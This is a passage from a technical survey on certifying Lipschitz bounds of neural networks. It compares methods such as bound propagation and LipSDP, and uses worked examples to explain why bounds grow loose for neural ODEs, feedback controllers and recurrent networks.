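On a 10-layer image classifier with about 7,800 hidden neurons, FastLip took 2.4 seconds and RecurJac 10.5 seconds on one processor core. In small regions, RecurJac's bounds were up to two orders of magnitude smaller than FastLip's.

Zhang and colleagues also show how to get more out of any local bound when certifying a classifier. If $L(t)$ bounds the Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius $t$ around an input, the output changes by at most

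$$\int_0^R L(t)\,dt \le R\,L(R)$$

within radius $R$. For example, if the bound is 2 up to radius 0.1 and 6 up to radius 0.2, the output changes by at most $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$, and not 1.2.

### Linear bounds passed back through the chain rule

RecurJac's intervals ignore that one gradient entry can affect several terms. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, replace them with straight lines. If $v$ lies between $p < 0$ and $q > 0$, and $s$ between 0 and 1, then

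$$\frac{p\,(q - v)}{q - p} \;\le\; sv \;\le\; \frac{q\,(v - p)}{q - p}.$$

Intervals give $p \le sv \le q$. The lines enclose half the area that these interval bounds do, and Shi and colleagues prove that no other valid line is tighter anywhere strictly between $p$ and $q$. If the sign of $v$ is known, the bounds are 0 and $v$.

The method first computes a range for every pre-activation. It then computes linear bounds on the gradient entries at each layer, starting at the output. Finally, it bounds the absolute values in the norm linearly and substitutes all the linear bounds into each other until only the last weight matrix, a constant, is left.

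As an example, take $\mathrm{relu}(|x| - 0.5) - \mathrm{relu}(|x| - 1.5)$ with $|x| = \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$, for $x$ between $-2$ and 2. All four neurons are undecided. The derivative is $s_1v - s_2v$, where $v$ is the difference of the second layer's slopes and lies between $-1$ and 1. With intervals, each term can reach 1, so the bound is 2. The lines give

$$s_1v - s_2v \le \frac{v + 1}{2} - \frac{v - 1}{2} = 1,$$

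which is the true constant. The variable $v$ cancels because the bounds still contain it.

The largest fully reported test shows the gain in scale from bound propagation. It used a classifier for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, with four convolutional layers and about 94,000 hidden neurons. LipSDP's matrix for this network would take up about 75 gigabytes. Bound propagation took 30 seconds per image on a graphics processor and gave an average bound of 1.05 million, compared with 12.5 million from RecurJac's relaxation and 365 million from the norm product.

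Even so, a bound of 1.05 million is of little use for certification. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, certifying a change of one grey level in 255 would require a margin of more than 8,000. Shi and colleagues report no lower bounds for this network, so it is unclear how much of the 1.05 million is looseness. They also say networks with tens of convolutional layers remain out of reach.

### Branching

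When time allows, Shi and colleagues split the problem at undecided neurons, fixing each neuron's slope at 0 in one branch and at 1 in the other. They choose which neurons to split by the area between the two lines, $(q - p)^2/2$, times the neuron's weight in the final bound.

On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, up to 60 seconds of branching lowered the average bound from 688 to 397. On a convolutional digit classifier, it lowered the bound only from 5,473 to 5,459, presumably because too many neurons were undecided.

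Unlike the search in LipBaB, this branching leaves the other neurons' ranges unchanged, so it does not rule out combinations of slopes that no input produces. It would still return 2 for $f_b$ around zero. These combinations probably explain why its bound on one small network was 15.82, above LipMIP's exact value of 15.71, even though it finished well before its time limit.

### Small and large regions

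That network has 16 inputs and hidden layers of 64 neurons. Shi and colleagues varied the size of the region, a box that allows each input to change by up to $\varepsilon$:

| $\varepsilon$ | LipMIP | RecurJac | Linear bounds | With branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
| 0.1 | unfinished | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 |
| 0.2 | unfinished | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |

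The linear bounds took between 4 and 7 seconds, and LipMIP took 404 seconds for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The simplest method available, the norm product, gives 33.02 for every $\varepsilon$, so the linear bounds without branching are looser than the norm product at $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

In a small region, almost every neuron is known to be always active or always inactive, so the method has little to relax. A few undecided neurons loosen the bound only slightly, as long as the gradient entries they multiply keep their sign.

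In a larger region, more neurons are undecided and the gradient entries vary more, until their signs are also unknown. The lines then allow impossible values. At $v = 0$ the product $sv$ is zero, but for $p = -1$ and $q = 1$ the lines allow anything between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. Each layer adds such errors to the ranges that the next layer uses. The norm product avoids this error because it uses only $|sv| \le |v|$.

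### Comparison with the semidefinite bounds

In the same test, LipSDP's global Euclidean bound, multiplied by $\sqrt{16} = 4$ to convert it to $\ell_\infty$, was 27.27. Bound propagation was tighter up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but at 0.2 LipSDP was tighter even than bound propagation with branching. Shi and colleagues include the converted values for reference only, since LipSDP was not designed for $\ell_\infty$. The conversion can only loosen LipSDP's bound, so it does not explain LipSDP's lead at 0.2.

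Depth affects the comparison too. For an eight-layer network of width 32 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the linear bounds gave 35.6 in 22 seconds. The converted LipSDP bound was 49.0 and took half an hour. RecurJac gave 195, which was worse than the norm product of 181.

| Method | Input norm in the tests | Activation functions | Example of a tested network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP | $\ell_2$ | finite slope bounds | 3,000 neurons in one layer |
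| LiPopt | $\ell_\infty$ | differentiable, finite slope bounds | 400 neurons, 95% of weights removed |
| Chen and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$ | ReLU | 80 neurons |
| GeoLIP | $\ell_\infty$ | finite slope bounds | 448 neurons |
| RecurJac | $\ell_\infty$ | slopes never negative | 7,800 neurons |
| Shi and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$ | finite slope bounds | 94,000 neurons |

Entry-by-entry bounds on the Jacobian suit the $\ell_\infty$ norm because the induced matrix norm is the largest row sum of absolute values, which does not depend on the signs of the entries. The Euclidean norm does depend on signs, but RecurJac's Euclidean bound uses only absolute values. For the matrix with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, it returns 2 instead of the true norm $\sqrt2$, even when the bounds on every entry are exact.

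The Euclidean results of *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* from 2025 therefore cannot be compared directly with the $\ell_\infty$ results of Shi and colleagues. For a network with one output, an $\ell_\infty$ bound is also a valid Euclidean bound, but it can be up to $\sqrt n$ times too large.

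## From a network to a differential equation: why the bounds grow loose

All the bounds so far apply to a network that runs once. In a simulation or a feedback loop, the network runs many times, and even an exact bound for the network can lead to a bound for the whole system that is far too large. For example, LipSDP's global bound for $-2\tanh(x)$ is 2, which is exact. In the differential equation $dx/dt = -2\tanh(x)$, two solutions that start between $-2$ and 2 approach each other, and after one unit of time the distance between them is at most 0.457 times its initial value. The standard bound on this factor, computed from the constant 2, is 7.39.

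### Three models that contain a network

The first model is the neural ODE, a differential equation $dx/dt = f(x)$ whose right-hand side $f$ is a network. As De Marinis, Murari and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation properties of neural ODEs*, explain, solving it numerically produces a deep network. Euler's method splits the time $T$ into $K$ steps of length $h = T/K$ and computes

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h f(x_k).$$

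Each step is a layer that adds a correction to its input, so $K$ steps form a residual network with $K$ copies of $f$. Writing the steps out as one deep network is called unrolling.

In the second model, the network is a controller $\pi$ and the controlled system, or plant, has its own differential equation. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, study the common case where the controller reads the state every $\delta$ seconds and holds its output until the next reading:

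$$\frac{dx}{dt} = g\big(x(t),\, \pi(x(k\delta))\big) \qquad \text{for } k\delta \le t \le (k+1)\delta.$$

The third model is a network trained to approximate a differential equation. It can replace the equation's right-hand side, or map the current state directly to the state one time step later. Its users want to know how sensitive it is to the starting state and how far its solutions drift from the true ones.

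In all three models, the relevant Lipschitz constant is that of the flow map $\Phi_T$, which takes the starting state $x(0)$ to the state $x(T)$. It can be larger or smaller than the constant of the right-hand side $f$. For example, if $f = 0$, then $f$ has constant 0, but $\Phi_T$ is the identity and has constant 1.

The derivative $\Psi$ of the flow map follows the variational equation

$$\frac{d\Psi}{dt} = J(x(t))\,\Psi, \qquad \Psi(0) = I,$$

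where $J$ is the Jacobian of $f$. On a convex set of starting states, the flow map's Lipschitz constant is the largest $\|\Psi(T)\|$. Computing it exactly would require the Jacobian along every solution. The usual bounds replace $J(x(t))$ with something simpler, and how loose they are depends on what the replacement leaves out.

### Grönwall's bound

The simplest replacement is a single number, the Lipschitz constant $L$ of $f$. Let $d(t)$ be the distance between two solutions $x$ and $y$. It cannot grow faster than the velocities differ, so

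$$d'(t) \le \|f(x(t)) - f(y(t))\| \le L\,d(t).$$

The function $e^{-Lt}d(t)$ therefore never increases, which gives Grönwall's bound:

$$d(T) \le e^{LT}\,d(0).$$

For Euler's method, the triangle inequality gives a factor of at most $1 + hL$ per step and $(1+hL)^K$ over $K$ steps. With $h = T/K$, this approaches $e^{LT}$ from below as the steps get shorter.

Grönwall's bound is the best possible if $L$ is all we know about $f$, because the equation $dx/dt = Lx$ attains it. Matzakos (2026), in *Activation Saturation and Floquet Spectrum Collapse in Neural ODEs*, uses a local $L$, which is valid while both solutions stay in the region it covers, and shows how the flow bound magnifies errors in $L$. Overestimating $L$ by a factor $c$ multiplies the flow bound by $e^{(c-1)LT}$. For $LT = 10$, a 20% overestimate makes the bound 7.4 times larger.

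For a network that imitates a true system, each moment adds some model error. If the two right-hand sides differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the distance between the learned and the true solution is at most

$$e^{LT}d(0) + \frac{\varepsilon}{L}\big(e^{LT} - 1\big).$$

The constant $L$ here can be that of the true system or the learned one, and the choice determines the states at which the error bound $\varepsilon$ must hold. *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) uses the constant of the learned right-hand side and the model error along the true solution. For a learned one-step map, *Flow marching for a generative PDE foundation model* (2025) uses the constant of the true map and the errors along the model's own trajectory. The first choice suits a certified network bound because the errors can then come from recorded data.

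Suppose the true equation is $dx/dt = -2\tanh(x)$, the learned right-hand side is 0.01 too high everywhere, and both solutions start at 2. At $T = 5$ the bound on their distance is 110, but the actual distance is about 0.005 because both solutions have nearly come to rest.

### A damped equation worked through

The equation $dx/dt = -2\tanh(x)$ has an exact solution, which makes it a good test:

$$\sinh x(t) = e^{-2t}\sinh x(0).$$

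Differentiating with respect to the starting state gives the slope of the flow map,

$$\frac{dx(T)}{dx(0)} = e^{-2T}\,\frac{\cosh x(0)}{\cosh x(T)}.$$

For $T = 1$ and starting states between $-2$ and 2, the slope ranges from 0.135 at 0 to 0.457 at the two ends.

Grönwall's bound is $e^2 = 7.39$. Applying the triangle inequality to ten Euler steps of length 0.1 gives a bound of $1.2^{10} = 6.19$. Shorter steps make this bound looser, and 100 steps give 7.24.

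The triangle inequality treats $x$ and $0.2\tanh(x)$ separately, although the step is their difference, $x - 0.2\tanh(x)$. The slope of the step is $1 - 0.2\,(1 - \tanh^2 x)$, which lies between 0.8 and 0.986 on $[-2, 2]$. No solution that starts in this interval leaves it, so the Lipschitz constant of ten steps is at most $0.986^{10} \approx 0.867$.

The interval of possible states also shrinks. It is $[-1.81, 1.81]$ after one step and $[-0.54, 0.54]$ before the tenth step. Recomputing the largest slope on each new interval lowers the factor per step from 0.986 at the start to 0.848 at the end, and the product of these factors is 0.463.

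| Method | Bound on the flow or its Euler approximation |
|---|---|
| Grönwall | 7.39 |
| ten Euler steps, triangle inequality | 6.19 |
| slope of the whole step, range fixed at $[-2, 2]$ | 0.867 |
| slope of the whole step, new range at every step | 0.463 |
| true constant of the flow map | 0.457 |

The value 0.463 is the exact constant of the ten-step network, and the remaining difference comes from Euler's method. A bound for the unrolled network may not hold for the differential equation. For $dx/dt = -x$ and $T = 1$, ten Euler steps have the constant $0.9^{10} = 0.349$, which is below the flow map's 0.368. If the deployed software takes the same Euler steps, the unrolled network's constant is the relevant one. A certificate for the differential equation must also account for the solver's error.

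### Norms lose the sign of damping

The largest reduction in the table comes from keeping the slope's minus sign. The function $-2\tanh(x)$ is steepest at zero, where its slope is $-2$ and nearby solutions approach each other fastest. Grönwall's bound uses the absolute value of the slope, so it is computed as if nearby solutions separated fastest there.

The equations $dx/dt = 2x$ and $dx/dt = -2x$ are time reversals of each other and have the same Lipschitz constant, but over one unit of time their flow maps have Lipschitz constants 7.39 and 0.135. *Modeling collective behaviors* (2018) notes that for linear systems, the norm bound on the matrix exponential is often too conservative because it is the same in forward and reverse time. One-sided Lipschitz constants take the direction of time into account.

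A system with damping in only one direction shows how large the loss can be. Matzakos tests his results on the Stuart–Landau oscillator,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - y - x(x^2 + y^2), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x + y - y(x^2+y^2).$$

All its solutions except the one that stays at the origin approach the unit circle and travel around it once every $2\pi$ units of time. Two solutions on the circle stay the same distance apart, and a solution slightly off the circle is drawn towards it. The true Lipschitz constant over one turn is therefore about 1 for starting states close together and near the circle. The norm of the Jacobian on the circle is $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$, so Grönwall's bound over one turn is about 3.9 million.

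Matzakos's theorem on neural ODEs has the same limitation. It bounds the Floquet exponents of a periodic solution, which are the average rates at which neighbouring solutions separate from it or approach it over one period. If the Jacobian's norm is at most $C$, these exponents lie between $-C$ and $C$. For the oscillator they are 0 and $-2$, so $C$ must be at least 2, and the theorem cannot rule out growth at rate 2.

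The loss is worst for stiff systems, where some components decay much faster than others. Alvarez Loya, Serino and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Preserving Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Stiff Systems*, learn equations of the form $du/dt = Au + g(u)$. They can build $A$ so that all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, which makes the linear part damped. Yet their bound on the error of a learned solution has the exponent $\|A\| + L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $g$. With a single state, $A = -100$ and $L = 1$, the bound grows like $e^{101t}$, while neighbouring solutions approach each other at a rate of at least 99. (The theorem takes $L$ from the learned network, but the printed proof needs the constant of the true $g$.)

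In a feedback loop, the norm also counts a stabilising controller as a source of instability. Zhang, Ruan and Xu derive a bound for one control step. Suppose $g$ has Lipschitz constants $L_x$ in the state and $L_u$ in the control, and the controller has constant $L_\pi$. Two runs at distance $d$ receive controls that differ by at most $L_\pi d$ throughout the step. Grönwall's argument then bounds the growth factor of the distance by

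$$(1 + \delta L_uL_\pi)\,e^{\delta L_x}.$$

For the unstable plant $dx/dt = x + u$ and the controller $u = -2x$, which two ReLUs can represent exactly, the bound with $\delta = 0.1$ is $1.2\,e^{0.1} = 1.33$ per step and 16.8 after ten steps. The exact factor is 0.895 per step and 0.329 after ten. A stronger controller, such as $u = -3x$, would bring the two runs together faster but raise the bound. Zhang, Ruan and Xu use the inequality to prove that a finite constant exists, and their verification tool estimates local constants separately.

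### Worst directions that do not line up

With several states, multiplying the constants of single steps loses accuracy even when each one is exact. Suppose two successive steps multiply the state by

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix} \quad \text{and then} \quad \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each step has Lipschitz constant 2, so multiplying the constants gives a bound of 4. The second step undoes the first, so the true constant for the two steps together is 1. The first step stretches one coordinate and the second stretches the other, so no difference between two states is stretched twice.

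This is the same loss as in the norm-product bound, with time steps in place of layers. It matters more here because there are usually many more steps than layers. If the pair of steps repeats ten times, the product of the constants is about a million, but the true constant is still 1.

### Slopes that change at every step

Slope bounds keep the sign of damping, but they let each slope take any value in its range at every time step. A certificate built on a network's slope ranges $[\alpha_i, \beta_i]$ therefore holds for every linear system whose slopes stay within those ranges, including systems whose slopes switch at the worst possible moments. A solution of the real system can rarely switch slopes this way, because its state determines the slopes.

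A loop with one state and one ReLU shows how much this can cost:

$$x_{k+1} = -0.5\,x_k + 1.5\,\mathrm{relu}(-x_k).$$

The step has slope $-0.5$ for positive $x_k$ and $-2$ for negative $x_k$. The state changes sign at every step, so the two slopes alternate. Starting from 2, the loop visits $-1$, 2, $-1$ and so on. Every two steps return the state to its earlier value, so the true constant after ten steps is 1. The slope bounds allow $-2$ at every step, so any valid bound based on them is at least $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

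Narrower ranges help only if the starting region excludes zero. When the starting region is $[1, 2]$, the next states lie in $[-1, -0.5]$, all slopes are known, and the bound is exact. When it is $[-1, 1]$, every later range also contains zero, and the bound stays at 1,024.

Smooth systems in continuous time have the same problem. The oscillator

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -x - 3\tanh(x)$$

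behaves like a mass on a spring whose stiffness lies between 1 and 4, depending on $x$. The difference between two solutions also moves like a mass on a spring, with a stiffness that varies over time between 1 and 4. If the stiffness could be chosen freely, one would set it to 4 whenever the mass moves towards the centre and to 1 whenever it moves away. Each swing from one side to the other would then take about 2.36 units of time and end twice as far out as the last. After ten swings the difference would be 1,024 times as large.

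In the real oscillator the energy stays constant, so each solution repeats its own swing. Neighbouring solutions separate because their periods differ slightly, and the distance between them grows roughly in proportion to time. The slope bounds do not contain this information.

### Ranges and slopes widen each other

The value 0.463 in the table depends on narrow ranges for the state, which came from following the two ends of the interval. A method can also compute the range from a Lipschitz bound, as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* does for the layers of a network. For the damped equation, the ball of radius 2 around 0 then becomes a ball of radius $0.986 \times 2 = 1.97$ after one step, although the true radius is 1.81. The wider ball includes flatter parts of $\tanh$, so the next step appears less damped than it is, and the next ball is also too wide. After ten steps the bound is 0.826, only slightly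 better than the 0.867 for a fixed range.

This kind of looseness doesn't depend on damping. The equation $dx/dt = x^2$ has the solution $x(t) = x(0)/(1 - x(0)\,t)$, and its flow map has slope $1/(1 - x(0)\,T)^2$. For starting states in $[0.9, 1.1]$ and $T = 0.5$, the flow map's true Lipschitz constant is 4.94. The right-hand side has slope $2x$, which is always positive here, so taking the norm doesn't change it.

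The largest state reached is 2.44. On the whole tube of states visited up to time $T$, the Lipschitz constant of $x^2$ is therefore 4.89, and Grönwall's bound is $e^{4.89 \times 0.5} = 11.5$. It is too high because solutions grow at that rate only at the very end. Splitting the time into equal pieces and using the largest slope on each piece reduces the loss:

| Pieces of time | Bound, using the exact range on each piece |
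|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 7.25 |
| 5 | 5.69 |
| 10 | 5.29 |
| true constant | 4.94 |

In practice the exact ranges are unknown. Suppose one follows the solution that starts at 1, which is $c(t) = 1/(1-t)$, and encloses all the others in an interval of radius $r(t)$ around it. The largest slope on that interval is $2(c + r)$, so a safe radius grows as

$$r' = 2(c + r)\,r.$$

The radius grows at a rate that depends on the radius itself. At $T = 0.5$, the resulting bound on the flow map's Lipschitz constant is $4/(1 - 2r_0)$, where $r_0$ is the starting radius. The true constant is $4/(1 - r_0)^2$.

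| Starting interval | Bound | True constant |
|---|---|---|
| $[0.9, 1.1]$ | 5.00 | 4.94 |
| $[0.7, 1.3]$ | 10.0 | 8.16 |
| $[0.6, 1.4]$ | 20.0 | 11.1 |
| $[0.5, 1.5]$ | infinite | 16.0 |

For small intervals, the feedback between range and slope is harmless. At $[0.5, 1.5]$, however, the bound is infinite, even though no solution has gone above 6.

Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, designed an algorithm that limits this feedback. They observe that $e^{Lt}$ grows exponentially even for some systems whose solutions all converge. Their algorithm simulates one solution and encloses its neighbours in a ball of radius $\Delta$. For each short time interval of length $\tau$, it first widens the ball to $\Delta e^{L\tau}$ (plus an allowance for simulation error), which gives a coarse but safe set. It then bounds the rate at which solutions separate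 on that set, and uses this rate, which may be negative, to compute the next, tighter radius.

Grönwall's bound thus applies to only one short interval at a time. With $L = 2$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the coarse set is 22% wider than the ball it starts from. *Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs* (2018) adopts this algorithm for circuits because a single rate for the whole time horizon is usually too conservative to use. If the result is still too wide to determine whether the system is safe, Fan and Mitra's verifier splits the starting set into smaller balls. In the damped example, using many small balls would also lower the bound from 0.826 towards 0.463, because each ball's centre would follow a real solution.

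### A semidefinite program over the unrolled model

Since an unrolled model is a deep network, LipSDP's constraints apply to it. Let $f$ have one hidden layer, $f(x) = W^1\phi(W^0x + b^0) + b^1$, with slopes between 0 and 1. For two runs of Euler's method, the state difference changes by

$$\Delta x_{k+1} = \Delta x_k + hW^1\Delta a_k,$$

where $\Delta a_k$ contains the differences of the hidden neurons' outputs. Give step $k$ a diagonal matrix of multipliers $T_k$ and an unknown positive semidefinite matrix $P_k$, and require

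$$\Delta x_{k+1}^\top P_{k+1}\Delta x_{k+1} + 2\Delta a_k^\top T_k\,(W^0\Delta x_k - \Delta a_k) \le \Delta x_k^\top P_k\,\Delta x_k$$

for all $\Delta x_k$ and $\Delta a_k$. The term with $T_k$ is never negative in the real network, so $\Delta x_k^\top P_k\Delta x_k$ never increases from one step to the next. With $P_0 = \rho I$ and $P_K = I$, it follows that $\|\Delta x_K\| \le \sqrt\rho\,\|\Delta x_0\|$.

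This program keeps the sign of damping. For the damped equation with $h = 0.1$, choose $P_k = 1$ and $T_k = 0.2$. The left-hand side becomes

$$(\Delta x - 0.2\,\Delta a)^2 + 0.4\,\Delta a\,(\Delta x - \Delta a) = \Delta x^2 - 0.36\,\Delta a^2,$$

which is at most $\Delta x^2$. The bound is 1 for any number of steps and any starting states, compared with 1.2 per step from the triangle inequality. With the slope range for $[-2, 2]$ the program gives 0.867, and with a new range at every step it gives 0.463.

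The program also accounts for directions. For the two diagonal matrices, $P_1$ with diagonal entries 0.25 and 4 satisfies the condition in both steps with $\rho = 1$, so the bound is exact.

The semidefinite program cannot remove the other two causes of looseness. Its multipliers are diagonal and each applies to a single time step, so no constraint links a neuron's slope at one step to its slope at the next. For the loop with alternating slopes, the program still returns a bound of 1,024. The slope ranges must come from a separate calculation, and any excess width in them carries over into the bound.

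In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) apply such a program to recurrent networks, which update a hidden state from its previous value and a new input. Their Lipschitz bound covers changes in every input of the sequence and in the initial hidden state. They get local slope ranges by propagating boxes from one time step to the next. In their published comparison, the gap between this bound and lower bounds found by search widens as the sequence gets longer.

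Hamelbeck and Schiffer's program grows with the horizon. With $m$ inputs, $n$ hidden units and $N$ time steps, the matrix has $mN + n(N+1)$ rows. For 3 inputs and 50 hidden units, that is 580 rows for 10 steps and 5,350 for 100. The result bounds only the last output of the sequence, so they solve the program again for every length up to $N$ and take the largest value.

A neural ODE needs more rows if its solver takes shorter steps, even when $T$ stays the same. At the growth rate seen in the 2019 LipSDP experiments, a horizon ten times as long would take roughly 600 times as long to certify with a single large matrix. The form with separate matrices $P_k$ avoids most of this extra time and, like GLipSDP, loses no accuracy if the matrices are all optimised together. Each step adds a condition of fixed size, with one row per state entry and hidden neuron. The matrices $P_k$ are only as large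 as the state, which in control systems often has only a few entries.

Another way to save time is to analyse a few steps at once and then start again. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) does this for reachable sets by unrolling $m$ control steps and restarting from the resulting enclosure. For a Lipschitz bound, we would restart by multiplying the constants of the blocks, which again ignores that consecutive blocks may stretch different directions most. If one block ends between the two diagonal matrices, the bound is 4 again.

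### When the plant is not a network

In a feedback loop, only the controller consists of neurons with known slope bounds. A linear plant adds no looseness, because its equation can be substituted into the matrix inequality. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) makes this substitution for plants of the form $x_{t+1} = A_tx_t + B_tu_t + c_t$ and writes the actuator's limits as two extra ReLU layers of the controller.

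Reach-SDP encloses the states themselves, not the differences between two runs, so it can provide the ranges a local Lipschitz bound needs. Because it follows one run at a time, it can use the inequality between pairs of neurons that made LipSDP-Network invalid. It solves one program per time step, each starting from the previous enclosure. The programs stay the same size, but the enclosures are no longer exact, and their excess carries over to later steps. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) identifies this accumulation as an open problem and suggests computing the set after several steps directly. It also leaves many nonlinear plants, and continuous time beyond Euler's method, to future work.

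One can treat a nonlinear plant by bounding the slopes of its nonlinear terms too, but these bounds are often cruder than those for an activation function. In a pendulum, gravity contributes $-\sin(x)$ to the acceleration, where $x$ is the angle from the hanging position. Over all angles, the slope of $\sin$ lies between $-1$ and 1. A certificate that uses this range must also cover a pendulum balanced upside down, which falls away from that position. If the angle provably stays within 1 radian, the slope lies between 0.54 and 1, and gravity always pulls the pendulum back.

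Some terms have no finite bound on their slope. The water tanks that Hamelbeck and Schiffer simulate to train their networks drain at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{x}$, where $x$ is the water level. The slope of $\sqrt{x}$ grows without limit as the tank empties. For $dx/dt = -\sqrt{x}$ on levels between 0 and 1, Grönwall's bound is therefore infinite. The true Lipschitz constant of the flow map after one unit of time is 0.5, because the steep slope only makes two nearly empty tanks approach the same level faster. Hamelbeck and Schiffer's certificates apply to the recurrent networks trained on the tanks, not to the tanks themselves.

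The other way is to replace the plant with a network. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, compute a guaranteed bound $\varepsilon$ on the approximation error and treat this error as a disturbance that acts on the network model. This is enough to enclose the reachable states, but not to bound a Lipschitz constant. If one step of the network model has constant $L$, two runs of the real plant satisfy

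$$d_{k+1} \le L\,d_k + 2\varepsilon,$$

because the disturbance may push them in opposite directions. With $L = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound on their distance settles at 0.2, even for two runs that start at the same point and therefore never separate. A Lipschitz constant for the plant requires a bound on how fast the approximation error changes with the state. If the error's Jacobian has norm at most $\eta$, one step of the plant has constant at most $L + \eta$, and $\eta$ can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is small. For example, the error $0.01\sin(100x)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 1.

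## What has been measured on recurrent, closed-loop and ODE-based models

Looseness is harder to measure on real models than on small worked examples, because the exact Lipschitz constant of a model that runs for many steps is unknown. The clearest measurement comes from recurrent networks, where a semidefinite bound stayed within about 30% of the largest sensitivity a search found. Studies of networks that control a plant mostly report other results, such as the size of a reachable set or whether a stability proof succeeds.

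### Recurrent networks trained on water tanks

Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 recurrent networks to predict the levels of three connected tanks from the inflows, using 1,000 simulated sequences of 100 steps. Each network updates its hidden state by

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

and computes its prediction from $h_t$ with a linear layer. For every sequence length from 1 to 100, they compared the certified bound with two lower bounds. The first is the largest ratio of output change to input change among ten million random pairs. The second comes from gradient ascent on the inputs and their perturbations, repeated from five random starts.

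At sequence length 1, the certified bound was less than 1% above the result of gradient ascent. The gap widened with length and levelled off at about 30%, so the looseness is at most about 1.3. These figures are averages over the 100 networks, and individual networks may have larger gaps. Hamelbeck and Schiffer think most of the 30% comes from the relaxation and not from gradient ascent missing the maximum, but they cannot check this without exact values. Random sampling did much worse than gradient ascent on long sequences.

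The bound is so good at length 1 because, if $W_h$ is invertible, any desired set of pre-activations can be produced by choosing the initial hidden state. Every combination of slopes therefore occurs, and the slope constraints allow almost nothing that the network cannot do. Over several steps, the pre-activations can no longer all be chosen independently. A network with 3 inputs and 50 hidden units has 500 pre-activations in ten steps, but only 80 numbers (the initial state and the inputs) to set them with.

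The networks were also an easy case. Hamelbeck and Schiffer penalised recurrent matrices with a norm above 1 during training, and stopped only once the norm was below 1. Since tanh has slopes of at most 1, any difference in the hidden state then shrinks at every step. For the one-neuron network $h_t = \tanh(0.9\,h_{t-1} + 0.3\,x_t)$, the triangle and Cauchy–Schwarz inequalities already give the bound

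$$\sqrt{0.9^{2N} + 0.09\,\frac{1 - 0.9^{2N}}{1 - 0.9^2}}$$

after $N$ steps. It is 0.95 for one step, 0.73 for ten, and approaches 0.69. It is also exact, because all slopes equal 1 when the state and the inputs are zero. The curves in the experiment have the same shape, falling over roughly the first ten steps and then staying flat.

The 30% figure is therefore weak evidence about models whose steps can amplify differences, such as the loop with alternating slopes, where any slope-based bound is at least 1,024 times too large after ten steps. Hamelbeck and Schiffer also do not report a norm-based bound for their networks, so it is unclear how much the semidefinite program improved on one.

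They also tested local slope ranges by restricting the inputs and the initial hidden state to values between $-1$ and 1. This lowered the certified bound by only 1.1% on average (0.8% for sequences of up to 10 steps and 1.3% for the longest). They attribute the small gain to tanh being steepest at zero, which lies well inside this range, and concluded that it does not justify giving up a bound that holds for all inputs. But this region covers the whole normalised input range, and local bounds for feedforward networks improve most on small regions, which they did not test.

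All these numbers concern the last output of a sequence. The Lipschitz constant for the whole sequence of outputs is never smaller than the largest single-output constant, and it can be up to $\sqrt N$ times larger, which is a factor of 10 for 100 steps. A guarantee for an entire predicted trajectory has to allow for that factor. Hamelbeck and Schiffer argue instead that a whole-sequence constant would understate the sensitivity. In their example, the inputs of two steps change by 4 and 3, and the outputs by 5 and 0, so the ratio is 1 for the whole sequence but 1.25 for the first step alone. But a Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio over all pairs of inputs, and the whole-sequence ratio is at least 1.25 when only the first input changes, by the same 4.

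### Reachable sets from estimated constants

DeepNNC, the verification tool of Zhang, Ruan and Xu, uses Lipschitz constants of the closed loop to find the range of each state coordinate at a chosen time. It treats the simulation as a black box $\varphi$ that maps a starting state to that coordinate. Suppose $\varphi$ has Lipschitz constant $l$ on an interval $[a, b]$. Starting from the two ends, $\varphi$ cannot fall faster than $l$, so its minimum is at least

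$$R = \frac{\varphi(a) + \varphi(b)}{2} - \frac{l\,(b - a)}{2}.$$

The tool runs a new simulation at the point where the two descending lines meet, splits the interval there, and continues with the piece with the lowest $R$. It stops when $R$ is within a tolerance of the lowest simulated value. When several starting coordinates are uncertain, it nests one such search inside another.

A loose constant slows the computation here but doesn't make it less accurate, because the term $l\,(b-a)/2$ shrinks as the pieces get smaller. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows in proportion to $l$ for each uncertain coordinate. For the controlled unstable plant of the previous section, the Grönwall-type bound after ten steps was 16.8, while the exact constant was 0.329. Using the bound instead of the exact constant could require 51 times as many simulations with one uncertain coordinate, and about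 2,600 times as many with two comparably sensitive ones.

DeepNNC avoids this cost by estimating $l$ from the simulations. Let $m_i$ be the observed slope between the ends of piece $i$, and $M$ the largest observed slope. Let $d_i$ be the width of the piece, and $D$ the largest width. The local estimate is

$$l_i = r \cdot \max\!\big(m_{i-1},\, m_i,\, m_{i+1},\, M d_i / D\big), \qquad r > 1.$$

On narrow pieces the neighbouring slopes decide the estimate, and on wide pieces the largest slope seen anywhere does.

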